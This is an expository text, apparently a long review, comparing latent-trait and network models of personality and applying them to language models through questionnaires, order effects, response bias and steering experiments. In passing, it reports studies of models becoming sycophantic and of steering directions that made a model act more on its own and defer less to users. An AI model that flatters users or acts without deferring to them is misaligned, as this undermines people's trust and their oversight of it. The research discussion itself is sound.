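The equivalence is between broad families of models, but psychologists usually have a narrower model in mind, such as a single trait behind all the items or a network where many pairs of items have no direct connection. These two narrower models lead to different correlations.

Suppose a single factor causes three ratings, each with a loading of 0.7. The raw correlation between any two is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The partial correlation, with the third rating held fixed, is

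(0.49 − 0.49²) / (1 − 0.49²) = 0.33

In the earlier example with loadings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the partial correlation is smaller than the raw one but above zero. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp, 2018) proves that if one factor causes all the items, the partial correlation of two items always lies between zero and their raw correlation, whichever of the other items one holds fixed. The paper's test rejects the single factor when a partial correlation is stronger than the raw one or has the opposite sign. The paper demonstrates the test on fourteen extraversion items.

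The calculation also answers an objection by Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger, who worried that partial correlations wrongly remove whatever all the items share. If so, data from a single trait should give a network without connections. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, replied that this cannot be right. As the figure of 0.33 shows, a single trait with loadings below 1 leaves every pair of items connected.

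A chain of influences produces a different pattern of correlations. Suppose starting conversations leads to friendships and friendships lead to party invitations, with a correlation of 0.5 at each link and no other connection. Conversations and invitations then correlate at 0.25, and their partial correlation with friendships held fixed is zero. A single factor could reproduce this only if friendships had a loading of exactly 1, meaning they measured the trait without error.

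In practice the difference can be hard to see. With ten items instead of three, loadings of 0.7 give partial correlations of only 0.10 when the other eight items are held fixed. In a sample of 500 people the sampling error is about 0.045, so many of these correlations would be hard to distinguish from zero. Failing the test is also evidence only against a single factor, and a trait theorist can add a second factor. Passing the test is even weaker evidence for a trait, because the causal network with three equal connections also passes, with raw correlations of 0.62 and partial correlations of 0.38.

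*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) therefore proposes comparing the two ideas directly by computing how likely the data are under a one-factor model and under a network with few connections. Kan, De Jonge and colleagues conclude in *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* that the standard software for structural equation models is not suitable for such comparisons.

The distribution of scores can also help distinguish the two models, because strong connections in a network produce two peaks. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people answering 20 items, with connections of equal weight between all pairs of items, and fitted a Rasch model with a normally distributed trait. The normal distribution was adequate up to a weight of about 0.054, and their test rejected it at weights of about 0.066 and above. But a mixture of two normal distributions improved the fit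 for stronger connections, so a trait theorist can respond by supposing that there are two kinds of people.

*Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires* (Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2026) fits factor analysis and three extensions of the Ising model to eleven questionnaire datasets. The extensions allow more than two answer options. In the most polarizing questionnaires, the distribution of factor scores had several peaks, and only the Ising-type models reproduced them. The paper's factor model assumes a normal distribution, so it could not have produced several peaks whatever caused the answers. Its failure is evidence against normally distributed traits, but it does not settle whether traits exist. Armanetti and colleagues also note that network models can recover meaningful structure from data that a common cause produced.

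### Whether the trait is real

Kruis and Maris conclude that psychologists have been using one statistical model with three interpretations. They find it theoretically implausible that a latent variable causes symptoms such as poor sleep and loss of energy without the symptoms affecting each other. The statistical equivalence of the three interpretations would explain why models that assume this have still fitted so well.

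Epskamp and colleagues go further and call the trait a "convenient fiction" in cases where the data come from a network. The proof gives them some support. Once a person's answers are known, θ has a normal distribution with mean w · s and variance w, so one could generate it by multiplying the total score by w and adding random noise. Asking more questions should measure a real trait more precisely, but Marsman and colleagues noticed that the variance of this θ stays at w however many items there are, unless the connections weaken as the number of items grows.

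Borsboom, who co-wrote *Network Psychometrics*, argued in 2003 that anyone who seriously uses a latent variable model has to treat the trait as real. The equivalence allows another use of the model, as a summary of a cluster of connected items. But Epskamp and colleagues acknowledge that, conversely, a network may fit because unobserved common causes produced the cluster, in which case the connections are not real. Good fit has long been one of the main arguments for traits, but the proof shows that it does not favor either explanation.

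*Latent Variable Models and Networks* argues that two models that fit equally well need not be equally plausible. A simple assumption in one can become a very strange one in the other. For example, Epskamp and colleagues work out the latent-trait version of a chain of three items with weights of 0.5, which needs two traits. The first raises all three items, with coefficients of 0.84, 1.19 and 0.84. The second raises item 1 and lowers item 3, with coefficients of 0.84, 0 and −0.84. The network simply has no direct connection between items 1 and 3, whereas the latent-trait version needs two separate traits to cancel each other exactly, which a trait theorist would have trouble explaining.

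Translating a trait into a network can be just as awkward. If a single trait affects the items with different strengths a_i, the equivalent network has w_ij = a_i · a_j for every pair. The trait explains this pattern, but a network theorist would have to say why the influence between liking people and liking parties is the product of two numbers, one for each item, that also determine all of those items' other connections.

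The same network can be translated into different sets of traits. Because x_i² is always 1, adding any number to the weight of an item with itself leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the resulting traits. Marsman and colleagues show two versions of one network with very different loadings. The loadings alone are therefore poor evidence of which traits a person has.

Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, defend latent variables in another way. They hold that the stable state a person settles into is a real property of the person that emerges from the components and is more than a list of them. A latent variable can represent this property even if no particular part of the brain corresponds to it. This is a reasonable sense of "real", but Ben's stable sociability shows that a trait can be real in this sense without being a common cause.

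Epskamp and colleagues write that a network model would be refuted outright if someone identified the latent variable independently of the answers, for example as a shortage of serotonin, and showed that it causes the answers. They did not expect this to happen for abstract traits in humans. In language models, Lu and colleagues, and Frising and Balcells, found directions in the internal activations that are candidates for such a variable, but these directions would still have to pass the test of local independence.

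### Models with a trait and direct connections

Traits and direct connections can both exist, and Guyon and colleagues favor models that combine them. In one type, each trait causes its own items and the traits form a network with each other. In another, a trait causes all the items and some items also affect each other. For ratings, the second type extends the factor model by one term:

x_i = λ_i · θ + Σ_j β_ij · x_j + ε_i

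The coefficient β_ij is the direct effect of item *j* on item *i*. In a questionnaire with ten extraversion items, for example, the trait might explain most of the correlations, while a direct connection between two items about parties explains why they correlate more strongly than their loadings predict.

Researchers can estimate a model with both a trait and direct connections if they assume that most of the connections are zero, because the few exceptions then stand out. Without that assumption, they cannot tell from the answers how much of a correlation comes from the trait and how much from the connections. In the three-item example, one can leave half of every connection in place, a weight of 0.25, and apply Kac's integral only to the other half. The resulting model has one trait and three weaker connections, and it assigns all eight sets of answers the same probabilities as the original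 network, as would a model based on any other split.

Forcing item 1 to "yes" in this mixed model makes item 2 "yes" about 59 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent in the pure network and 50 percent in the pure trait model. The connection is half as strong as in the pure network, but it raises the rate above 50 percent by less than a third as much, because the trait already makes many people almost certain to answer "yes" or "no". An experimenter who measured 59 percent, and could rule out feedback on the trait, would know that the items influence each other and that this influence does not explain the whole correlation.

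## What would count as a personality network in a language model

To force one item and watch the others, as in the three-question example, a researcher has to decide what the items are. The table shows what each part of the theory corresponds to in a chatbot conversation.

| Part of the theory | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Liking parties | A kind of behavior in a reply, such as a blunt verdict |
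| Active component | The person is enjoying a party | The current reply contains the behavior |
| Connection | Friendships lead to party invitations | One behavior in the context changes the probability of another |
| External field | The death of a partner | The user's messages, an assigned role, steering |
| Stable state | Years of sociable habits | A pattern that the conversation returns to after a disturbance |

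Guyon and colleagues point out that network theorists leave it unclear whether a psychological attribute is the network or its stable state. In people, both belong to the same person. In a language model, the weights fix the network's connections, which are the same in every conversation, while a stable state exists only within one context. One model could therefore be sociable in one conversation and curt in another. Asking whether it is extraverted can mean asking how it behaves now or which state its conversations usually settle into.

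### Behaviors, answers or features

Cramer and colleagues require a component to have its own causes and effects. Suppose a chatbot often praises users and apologizes to them. If an instruction never to apologize stops the apologies but not the praise, praising and apologizing are two components. The phrases "great idea" and "wonderful idea" probably become more or less frequent together, so they count as one component.

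Experiments in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) suggest that a single behavior can have its own cause. A persona whose description contained the word "conversation" talked more than average in three tasks with different stories. When more abstract wording replaced the word, much of the extra talk disappeared. The evidence for this persona is modest (p = 0.026, one-tailed), but a second persona, told to "examine each available resource once", gave a similar result. With abstract wording, the correlation between its behavior in two of the stories fell from 0.80 to −0.05.

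Behaviors are hard to work with because someone has to decide what counts as blunt, for example, and because one sentence can express several behaviors. An experimenter who replaces a blunt verdict with a gentle one will probably also add praise and make the verdict longer.

Answers to questionnaire items are easier to score than behavior, but an answer is a report about a behavior and may have different causes. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same characteristics, with an average correlation of −0.07.

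Some answers may depend mostly on a habit of choosing one end of the scale. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tests for this by comparing 33 statements that express neuroticism with 27 that express its opposite. Let R_f and R_r be a respondent's average ratings of the two sets before any reverse scoring. A trait level θ pushes them in opposite directions, while a response bias b pushes both the same way. Across respondents, this gives

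Cov(R_f, R_r) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of the bias and the trait. The covariance was negative for people and positive for language models, so the bias varied more between models than the trait did. A bias like this is a common cause of the answers, although nobody would call it a personality trait.

Features are patterns in a model's internal activations that correspond to a recognizable meaning. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of many. They compared opposite behaviors in the same situation and found features for the opposite poles of personality traits. Intervening on these features changed the model's behavior in tests of social intelligence.

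These features clearly have effects, but a feature for extraversion as a whole is a poor network component. If it makes a model more talkative, more cheerful and fonder of parties, it does what a latent trait is supposed to do. A network needs narrower features, such as one for liking parties and another for liking people. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used features for single symptoms as components. For personality, expressed behaviors are better components than features because they stay in the context and can affect later replies. Features are then useful for measuring behaviors and finding possible common causes.

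### Two routes from one behavior to another

Borsboom's definition of a causal connection requires an outside intervention, which is simple when one behavior influences another through the text. The experimenter edits an earlier reply and counts how often the other behavior follows, as with the two poems.

Behaviors may also influence each other inside the model before any of them appears in the text. For example, while the model computes the start of a reply, a feature for sympathy may strengthen a feature for apology, so that the reply contains both. But this computation runs in one direction, from the first layer to the last. In a standard language model, the last layer's results can affect the first layer only through the newly added token. The number of layers therefore limits how many rounds two features can influence each other back and forth. Reinforcement that lasts longer has to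 pass through written text, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

The internal route is also harder to test. An experimenter can steer a model along a direction for sympathy and see whether apologies increase, but that direction may also partly encode apology. Steering would then increase both behaviors without either affecting the other.

### Are the weights the common cause?

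A model's weights determine how strongly its behaviors influence each other by either route. A trait theorist could conclude that the weights are the common cause of all the behaviors and that the network only describes the weights' effects. Wilt and colleagues raised a similar objection about people when they looked for the common causes of behavior in the nervous system.

A model's weights are the same in every conversation, so they alone cannot explain correlations in its behavior across conversations, such as being blunt throughout some and gentle throughout others. But weights differ between models, and they might contain a level of agreeableness that makes one model gentler than another.

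A network theorist's best answer is that the weights store many separate connections and no single trait level. Ben's network, for example, could be written down as six numbers, one for the influence of each of his three components on each of the others. All his sociable behavior depends on these numbers, but none of them represents his extraversion. Changing one number directly alters only one connection. If the trait theorist is right, there should instead be a number that raises all three behaviors when it increases.

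Experiments can test whether a model's weights resemble Ben's sheet. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares going along with a user's assertions with accepting claims from reliable sources. For each behavior, the paper selected the 1,000 weights to remove to suppress it. About a third of the weights were in both sets. Repeating the selection for sycophancy with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, while a control selection for retrieving facts shared far fewer weights. The two behaviors therefore seem to depend on only some of the same weights. But both involve accepting what the context contains, so less closely related behaviors might share fewer.

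The steering experiments in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) are less favorable to network theory. The paper reports steering directions for five traits, all of which mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less to the user. The direction for risk calibration changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but risk calibration by only 0.40. Autonomy and deference are nearly the same measure here, since both depend on how often the model asked the user something. Still, the pattern suggests one shared disposition toward acting independently. The directions also differed in the kinds of tools they made the model use, so a personality model with both a shared trait and separate connections may fit best.

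Frising and Balcells suggest that a trait could instead correspond to a small group of directions. This would explain why steering along a single direction works poorly, but the directions could equally be separate latent traits or parts of a network.

### Three sources of correlation

Suppose an analyst of chatbot conversations finds that blunt first replies often go with blunt second replies. Let A and B be 1 if the first and second reply are blunt and 0 if they are not. If *m* is the model and *r* its prompt or assigned role, their covariance is the sum of three terms:

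Cov(A, B) = Cov(E[A | m], E[B | m]) + E[Cov(E[A | m, r], E[B | m, r] | m)] + E[Cov(A, B | m, r)]

The terms represent, in order, differences between models, differences between prompts given to the same model, and any association between the two replies that remains when model and prompt are fixed.

For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of conversations with two models, where half the users of each model begin by asking for brutal honesty. One model is blunt 10 percent of the time without this request and 70 percent of the time with it. For the other, the rates are 30 and 90 percent. Even if no reply influences another, bluntness in the first and second replies will correlate at 0.40, with 0.04 coming from differences between the models and 0.36 from the request.

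Differences between models are large enough to produce whole factors. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires. Each request contained only one item, so no answer could influence another, but a single dimension still dominated the differences between models. Human ratings of 300 items linked this dimension to having an inner life and to social desirability. Similarly, the five factors in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* remained when the analysis used only each model's average answers.

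Assigned roles can affect scores much more than the choice of model does. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters who showed a characteristic weakly, moderately or strongly. The choice of model explained 0.3 percent of the variation in the characters' self-reports and 2.6 percent in observers' ratings. Self-report scores averaged below 2 for the weak version and around 28 to 30 for the strong one.

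A network drawn from such data can look just like a personality network. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) presents a "psychological network" of model-generated answers to a questionnaire about learning. Its connections are partial correlations between five scales, such as test anxiety and self-regulation, so they don't show whether any answer changed another.

In a language model, only the influence of earlier turns on later turns in the same conversation counts as the reinforcement that the theory describes. Many simulations of people leave out this influence by design. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, split behavior into a person's stable attributes, the identity that a situation calls up (such as parent or employee), and the situation itself. None of these is the person's previous behavior, which some simulations include by adding a record of past interactions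 to the written profile.

*Stable Personas* found that differences between conversations with identical instructions accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation, which hints that this influence is weak. If one blunt reply greatly increased the chance of another, small accidents at the start would make such conversations drift apart, with some ending up blunt and others gentle. But a strongly worded role pushes every conversation in the same direction, so the result is limited evidence about a chatbot without an assigned role.

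### How a conversation differs from a life

In a conversation, earlier replies can influence later ones but not the reverse, whereas the Ising formula assumes connections of equal strength in both directions. Behaviors can still reinforce each other over several turns, for example if a joke leads to a compliment and the compliment leads to another joke. The simulation of Anna and Ben is closer to this, but each of its steps depends only on the one before. A language model is conditioned on the whole context, so a rude remark from ten replies ago can still affect the next reply even though rudeness is no longer an active component.

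A language model carries nothing over between conversations unless the application stores it. A stable state may therefore last only for an hour of chat, which makes it more like a mood than a trait. It would be more like a trait if new conversations kept settling into the same state, as Ben becomes sociable again whenever he starts with no active component. This can happen without stored memory because the connections are in the weights.

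People's friends and other surroundings help maintain their habits. A chatbot's surroundings are mostly its user. A blunt reply may annoy the user, whose angry answer then leads to another blunt reply. A chatbot usually can't choose its user, whereas people have some choice of friends. If the model works with tools, it may also encounter the results of its earlier behavior, such as a careless comment it left in a file. Network theorists count these loops as legitimate connections, but an experimenter measuring the direct influence of one reply on the next has to hold the user's words and the tools' output fixed.

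### A grumpy character and a repeated phrase

Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to play a grumpy character, and it complains in every reply. The instruction is a common cause of all the complaints and, like the request for brutal honesty, belongs to the external field.

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave models agreeable or disagreeable roles in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone who needed comfort. The disagreeable characters scored 4.6 or 4.7 on a count of positive-emotion words in every setting, and the agreeable ones scored 10.3 or 10.4. Ratings by a language model differed less between roles in the dispute and the comforting conversation. Han and colleagues relate such variation to Whole Trait Theory, which describes a trait as a distribution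 of momentary states.

The grumpy character would involve a network only if the complaints also had effects of their own. To find out, the developer could delete the instruction after ten replies and leave the replies in place. If the model still complained more than it would have without those replies, the earlier complaints must have contributed, either directly or by implying a grumpy character.

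A chatbot that keeps writing "I hear you" presents the opposite problem. Earlier uses of the phrase may really lead to later ones, but the phrase is hardly a personality. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested such repetition in models that listen and speak at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not occurred before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted the word, the more often the model said it.

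One known part of the mechanism in text models is the induction head, a component that detects repeated patterns and helps continue them. In *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), induction heads in Llama 2 attended to the earlier mention of an item in the test sentences but not the control sentences. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a dispute over whether repetition loops come from repetitive training text or from properties of the trained network. Either could explain how the connection arose, as genes or upbringing might explain Ben's, but the connection exists in both cases.

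The repeated phrase influences only itself, which corresponds to an entry on the diagonal of Mottus and Allerhand's table of weights. A personality network also needs influences between different characteristics. An example would be "I hear you" making the chatbot more likely to ask about the user's feelings, in words that were not already in the context.

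## Questionnaire answers given separately and in sequence

A language model can be given each questionnaire item in a separate, empty context, or all the items in one conversation, where its earlier answers also condition its later ones. People can only take a questionnaire the second way, because they remember the answers they have just given. In-context spread is possible only when the items share a conversation, so comparing the two methods shows how much of the coherence in a model's answers could come from it.

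### One item per context

Suppose a model rates "Sympathize with others' feelings" in one context and "Insult people" in another, with the same instructions around both. The second computation has no access to the first answer. If *m* is the model and *r* the rest of the prompt,

P(x_1, x_2 | m, r) = P(x_1 | m, r) · P(x_2 | m, r)

When items are given separately, the answers are locally independent by design, with the model and prompt in place of the trait. If a researcher repeated two items a thousand times with the same model and prompt, the answers would be uncorrelated apart from chance. Any real correlation must come from differences between models or between prompts.

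Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues used this method on 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023 preprint, later published in a journal). They gave the models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and eleven tests of related characteristics. For each item, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible ratings as continuations of the prompt. Each prompt contained one item and one of 50 short self-descriptions, with remarks such as "I like to remodel homes". Varying the instructions as well gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

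In the larger models and those trained to follow instructions, ratings of items for the same trait went together, and the two questionnaires agreed with each other. The usual measure of such coherence is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of r̄, its standardized form is

α = k · r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) · r̄)

Alpha rises with the number of items. The 300-item questionnaire has about 60 items per trait, so an average correlation of only 0.10 between items would give an alpha of 0.87, which psychologists consider good.

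This coherence cannot come from in-context spread, because each answer was generated without the others in context. The self-descriptions are the obvious common causes. One mentions working in an animal shelter, which could raise the rating of every item about kindness.

A network theorist could reply that the influence happens inside a single computation, before the model gives its rating. The model may also have learned the correlation from text by people in whom one characteristic does lead to the other. Both are possible, but in neither case does one of the model's answers reinforce another. Answers given in a shared context are therefore evidence of reinforcement only if they are more coherent than answers given separately.

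### Recognizable items and response bias

Item wording can also make answers given separately coherent. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models easily recognize which trait a standard item measures. On the 44-item questionnaire, the intended trait explained an average of 49 percent of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance.

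They then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. The trait now explained only 24 percent of the variation. Rewriting a questionnaire about values in the same way lowered the figure less, from 53 to 43 percent, and that drop could be chance (p = 0.078).

Models may also have been trained on the questionnaires themselves. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found signs of prior exposure to widely used questionnaires in most of the models it tested. A model that has learned to associate "forgiving" with agreeableness, and agreeableness with good answers, can give matching ratings across separate contexts.

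Response bias is a further common cause. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* estimates trait and bias separately for each model, from its average rating R_f of items that express the trait and R_r of items that express the opposite. On a scale from 1 to 5,

trait = 3 + (R_f − R_r)/2
bias = (R_f + R_r)/2 − 3

Suppose a model gives an average rating of 4 both to items like "I worry about things" and to items like "I keep my cool". Its estimated neuroticism is 3, the middle of the scale, and its bias toward agreeing is +1. The model would look neurotic on a questionnaire with only the first kind of item and calm on one with only the second.

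Among 56 models that rated every item in a fresh context, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation, depending on the trait, compared with 9 to 16 percent among people. Five of the models gave every item the same number. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than people.

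A bias toward high ratings is unlikely to explain the coherence that Serapio-García and colleagues found on their 300-item questionnaire. Nearly half of the items are reverse-scored, so this bias would raise the score on about half the items and lower it on the rest, making the answers less coherent. Their respondents also had different assigned descriptions, whereas the 56 models had no roles. Assigned descriptions seem to create trait-like differences that models without roles mostly lack.

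### Factors across models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models from 49 families a Big Five questionnaire reworded for language models. Differences between the models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores. The five-factor structure did not appear, and four of the five scales correlated so strongly (0.92 or more) that they were practically one scale. Post-trained models scored higher on socially desirable traits than versions of the same models without post-training.

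Post-training could be the common cause that merges the scales. If it makes a model's answers more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, models that have had more of it will differ from the others on all three scales together. But the merged scales describe the small part of the variation that lies between models, and reveal little about what happens in a single conversation.

The 3 percent is compatible with the finding in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) that models have recognizable answer patterns, including which items they leave without a scorable answer. A difference can be consistent even when it is small relative to the overall range, as when a person is one centimeter taller than a colleague at every measurement.

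A questionnaire written for language models produced clearer factors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* asked about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered each of 300 items 30 times, always in a new conversation. The five factors were responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They were nearly identical in the two halves of the data. Each had an alpha of at least 0.93, and none correlated reliably with a Big Five trait.

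The five-factor model nevertheless fitted the answers badly. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and should usually be above 0.90, was 0.65 for the more flexible version and 0.53 for the strict one. These figures are rough, with only 25 language models and so many items, but they suggest that many answers remain correlated after controlling for the factors.

Network theorists treat such leftover correlations in data from people as a sign that items influence each other. Here the items could not influence each other, so the correlations must have another source, such as similar wording or a narrower common cause. Some of the leftover correlations in people could also come from such sources.

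Factors found in questionnaire answers may also not appear in behavior. The study had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests, and the average correlation between a model's description of itself and these ratings was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it much more guarded. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but a model's self-description still barely predicted how many words it wrote. A network of questionnaire answers could therefore be quite different from a network of expressed behaviors.

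*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that the dominant dimension explained 47 percent of the variation between models. If every pair of questionnaires correlated at about 0.46, the result would be the same figure. The method favors a general dimension because it keeps only the main direction of variation within each questionnaire.

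The researchers call it the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims human experiences. When they told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many of the dimension's items. Scores could differ widely even within one company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, a gap of almost two thirds of the full range of −10.3 to 8.1.

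### Graphs of humor items

Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, used exploratory graph analysis to look for clusters of items. The method starts from the usual network of partial correlations and divides it into communities, groups of items with more connections among themselves than to the rest. An algorithm finds these communities by taking short random walks along the connections. A walk tends to stay inside a tightly connected group, so items that walks often reach from each other end up in the same community. The number of communities is the estimated number of traits.

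The questionnaire has 32 items about four styles of humor: joking to get along with others, to cheer oneself up, to put others down, and to put oneself down. In answers from 1,071 people, the method recovered the four styles. Münker then had six open models, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, complete the questionnaire 1,000 times. None of them reproduced the four styles. Some could not be analyzed because they gave the same answer to certain items every time.

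In one condition, each item was presented in its own context. The prompt never changed, so by the equation above the answers were independent, and both accounts predict no structure. The method still found four to seven communities for the models it could analyze. These must come from chance, which is a reason not to read much into a graph of model answers.

Failing to find human personality factors in language models does not favor either the trait or the network account, since a trait theorist can say that the models have other traits, such as guardedness, and a network theorist can say that their behaviors are connected differently. To find any factor, a study also needs respondents who differ in it, and a thousand runs of one model with one prompt are more like a thousand measurements of one person than measurements of a thousand people.

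### The same items with a history

In Münker's other condition, the context also contained the five previous items and the model's answers to them. Everything else stayed the same, so any reliable increase in coherence had to come from this history. The table gives the range of Cronbach's alpha across the four humor styles.

| Respondents | No history | Five previous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.09–0.13 | 0.46–0.62 |
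| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06–0.12 | 0.30–0.55 |
| Mistral 123B | 0.18–0.21 | 0.16–0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08–0.12 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01–0.07 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.01–0.10 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Random numbers | 0.07–0.13 | |
| People | | 0.79–0.84 |

Random numbers also scored around 0.1, so values that low are no better than chance. When the models could see their earlier answers, the answers of two small models became clearly more coherent, while those of the other four hardly changed. For Mistral 7B, the alphas correspond to average correlations of about 0.10 to 0.17 between items of the same style, compared with roughly 0.4 for people.

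This is direct evidence that earlier answers can make later ones cohere, at least in some models. But Mistral 7B may simply have repeated recent numbers most of the time. The questionnaire rotates through the four humor styles, so only one of the five previous items belongs to the same style as the current one. Repeating recent numbers would therefore make all the items correlated, whatever their style. Mistral 7B's graph fits this explanation, since it had only two communities, which did not match the humor styles.

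Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared separate and shared contexts for the Big Five. Seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, rated 120 items. In the shared version, the conversation kept every earlier question and answer, so the rating of item *t* was a function of the item and the whole history:

r_t = f(q_t, (q_1, r_1), …, (q_{t−1}, r_{t−1}))

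The researchers ran each version three times while changing one detail, such as the order of the answer options, and measured the share of items that got the same score in all three runs. When the order of the options changed, GPT-4-Turbo's share was 45 percent without a history and 91 percent with one. When the wording of the instructions changed, the history lowered its share from 53 to 33 percent. In most of the other comparisons, the share was higher with a history, though Llama-3.1-8B was a frequent exception.

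Sandhan and colleagues attribute the improvement to in-context learning, in which a model treats earlier questions and answers as examples to follow. The more of this history they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, the closer its answers came to those it gave with the full history.

A higher share means that the three runs agree, not that the items of one trait fit together. A model that always chose "Moderately Accurate" would give identical answers in every run and show no trait. The history also led all the models to rate some items differently than they had in separate contexts, and the trait scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo shifted the most.

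When GPT-3.5-Turbo played 32 well-known fictional characters, answering the questions in a shared context instead of separately raised agreement between runs from 35 to 51 percent. It also brought the trait scores slightly closer to people's ratings of the characters. The role was the same in both conditions, so it alone cannot explain the answers given in the shared context.

### Why order should not matter

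Suppose one fixed trait causes all the answers, and the answers are independent given the trait. The probability of a set of answers is then a product of separate probabilities, averaged over the levels of the trait. A product is the same in any order, so the order of the items makes no difference. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint probability unchanged. For a questionnaire, the probability of each combination of answers has to stay the same when the items are reordered, with each answer still attached to its own item. The answers can't be swapped between items because some items get lower ratings than others, as "Insult people" does compared with "Sympathize with others' feelings".

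People's answers sometimes fail this test. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 percent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 percent did when asked after the same question about Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68 percent when his question came first and 60 percent when it came second. Order seems to matter much less in personality questionnaires, according to a study of people that Sandhan and colleagues cite.

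Sandhan and colleagues tried three orders of their 120 items: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. The trait scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. *LLMs and Personalities* also found that shuffling the questions changed models' answers substantially, and that larger models were generally more consistent.

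Some of the changes in answers between question orders are only random variation. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) measured this by having Gemini answer a media survey as 1,144 fictional Koreans, with the whole questionnaire in one request. Up to 14 percent of the personas changed their answer to a given item when the survey was repeated in the same order, compared with up to 32 percent when the order was random.

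Order effects like these rule out the possibility that one fixed trait causes each answer independently, but stable scores do not show that such a trait exists. Average trait scores can stay the same while the combinations of answers change, and answers could strongly influence each other even if their order had no effect at all.

For example, a program could answer the items in the earlier three-item network with weights of 0.5 by choosing the first answer with a coin toss and each later one with the correct probability given the answers so far. The second answer would be "yes" 81 percent of the time after a first "yes" and 19 percent of the time after a first "no". Yet every order of the items would give the same probabilities, because the network's connections are equally strong in both directions.

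### One pair of questions in both orders

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) examined order effects more closely in one small model, Qwen3-4B. Kang measured the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to a question. He then wrote each answer into the conversation in turn, as if the model had given it, and measured the probabilities of the answers to a second question. He repeated this with the questions in the opposite order.

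For one pair of questions from older opinion surveys, the results were as follows, with "yes" and "no" standing for the two options.

| Order | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A first | 38.7% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Question B first | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

When question B came first, the model almost always answered "no" to it. When B came after question A, the model repeated its answer to A. The questions and their order were the same whether that answer was "yes" or "no", so the answer to A had a causal effect on the answer to B, as in the forced-answer experiment.

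This effect could be pure repetition. Kang describes a rule by which the second answer copies the first with probability *r* and otherwise has the probability it would have in first place:

P(second = β | first = α) = r · [β = α] + (1 − r) · P(β in first place)

The bracket is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. When *r* is 1, the rule reproduces the table exactly. The order effect arises because question A sometimes gets a "yes" when asked first, but question B never does.

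The letters used to label the options also affected the results. Kang labeled the options A and B, repeated everything with the letters swapped, and averaged the results. Asking question A first raised the rate of "yes" answers to question B by about 68 percentage points with one labeling and about 9 with the other. The two answers always agreed, but the labeling changed how often the first one was "yes". A trait or a connection between opinions should not depend on whether "yes" is option A or option B.

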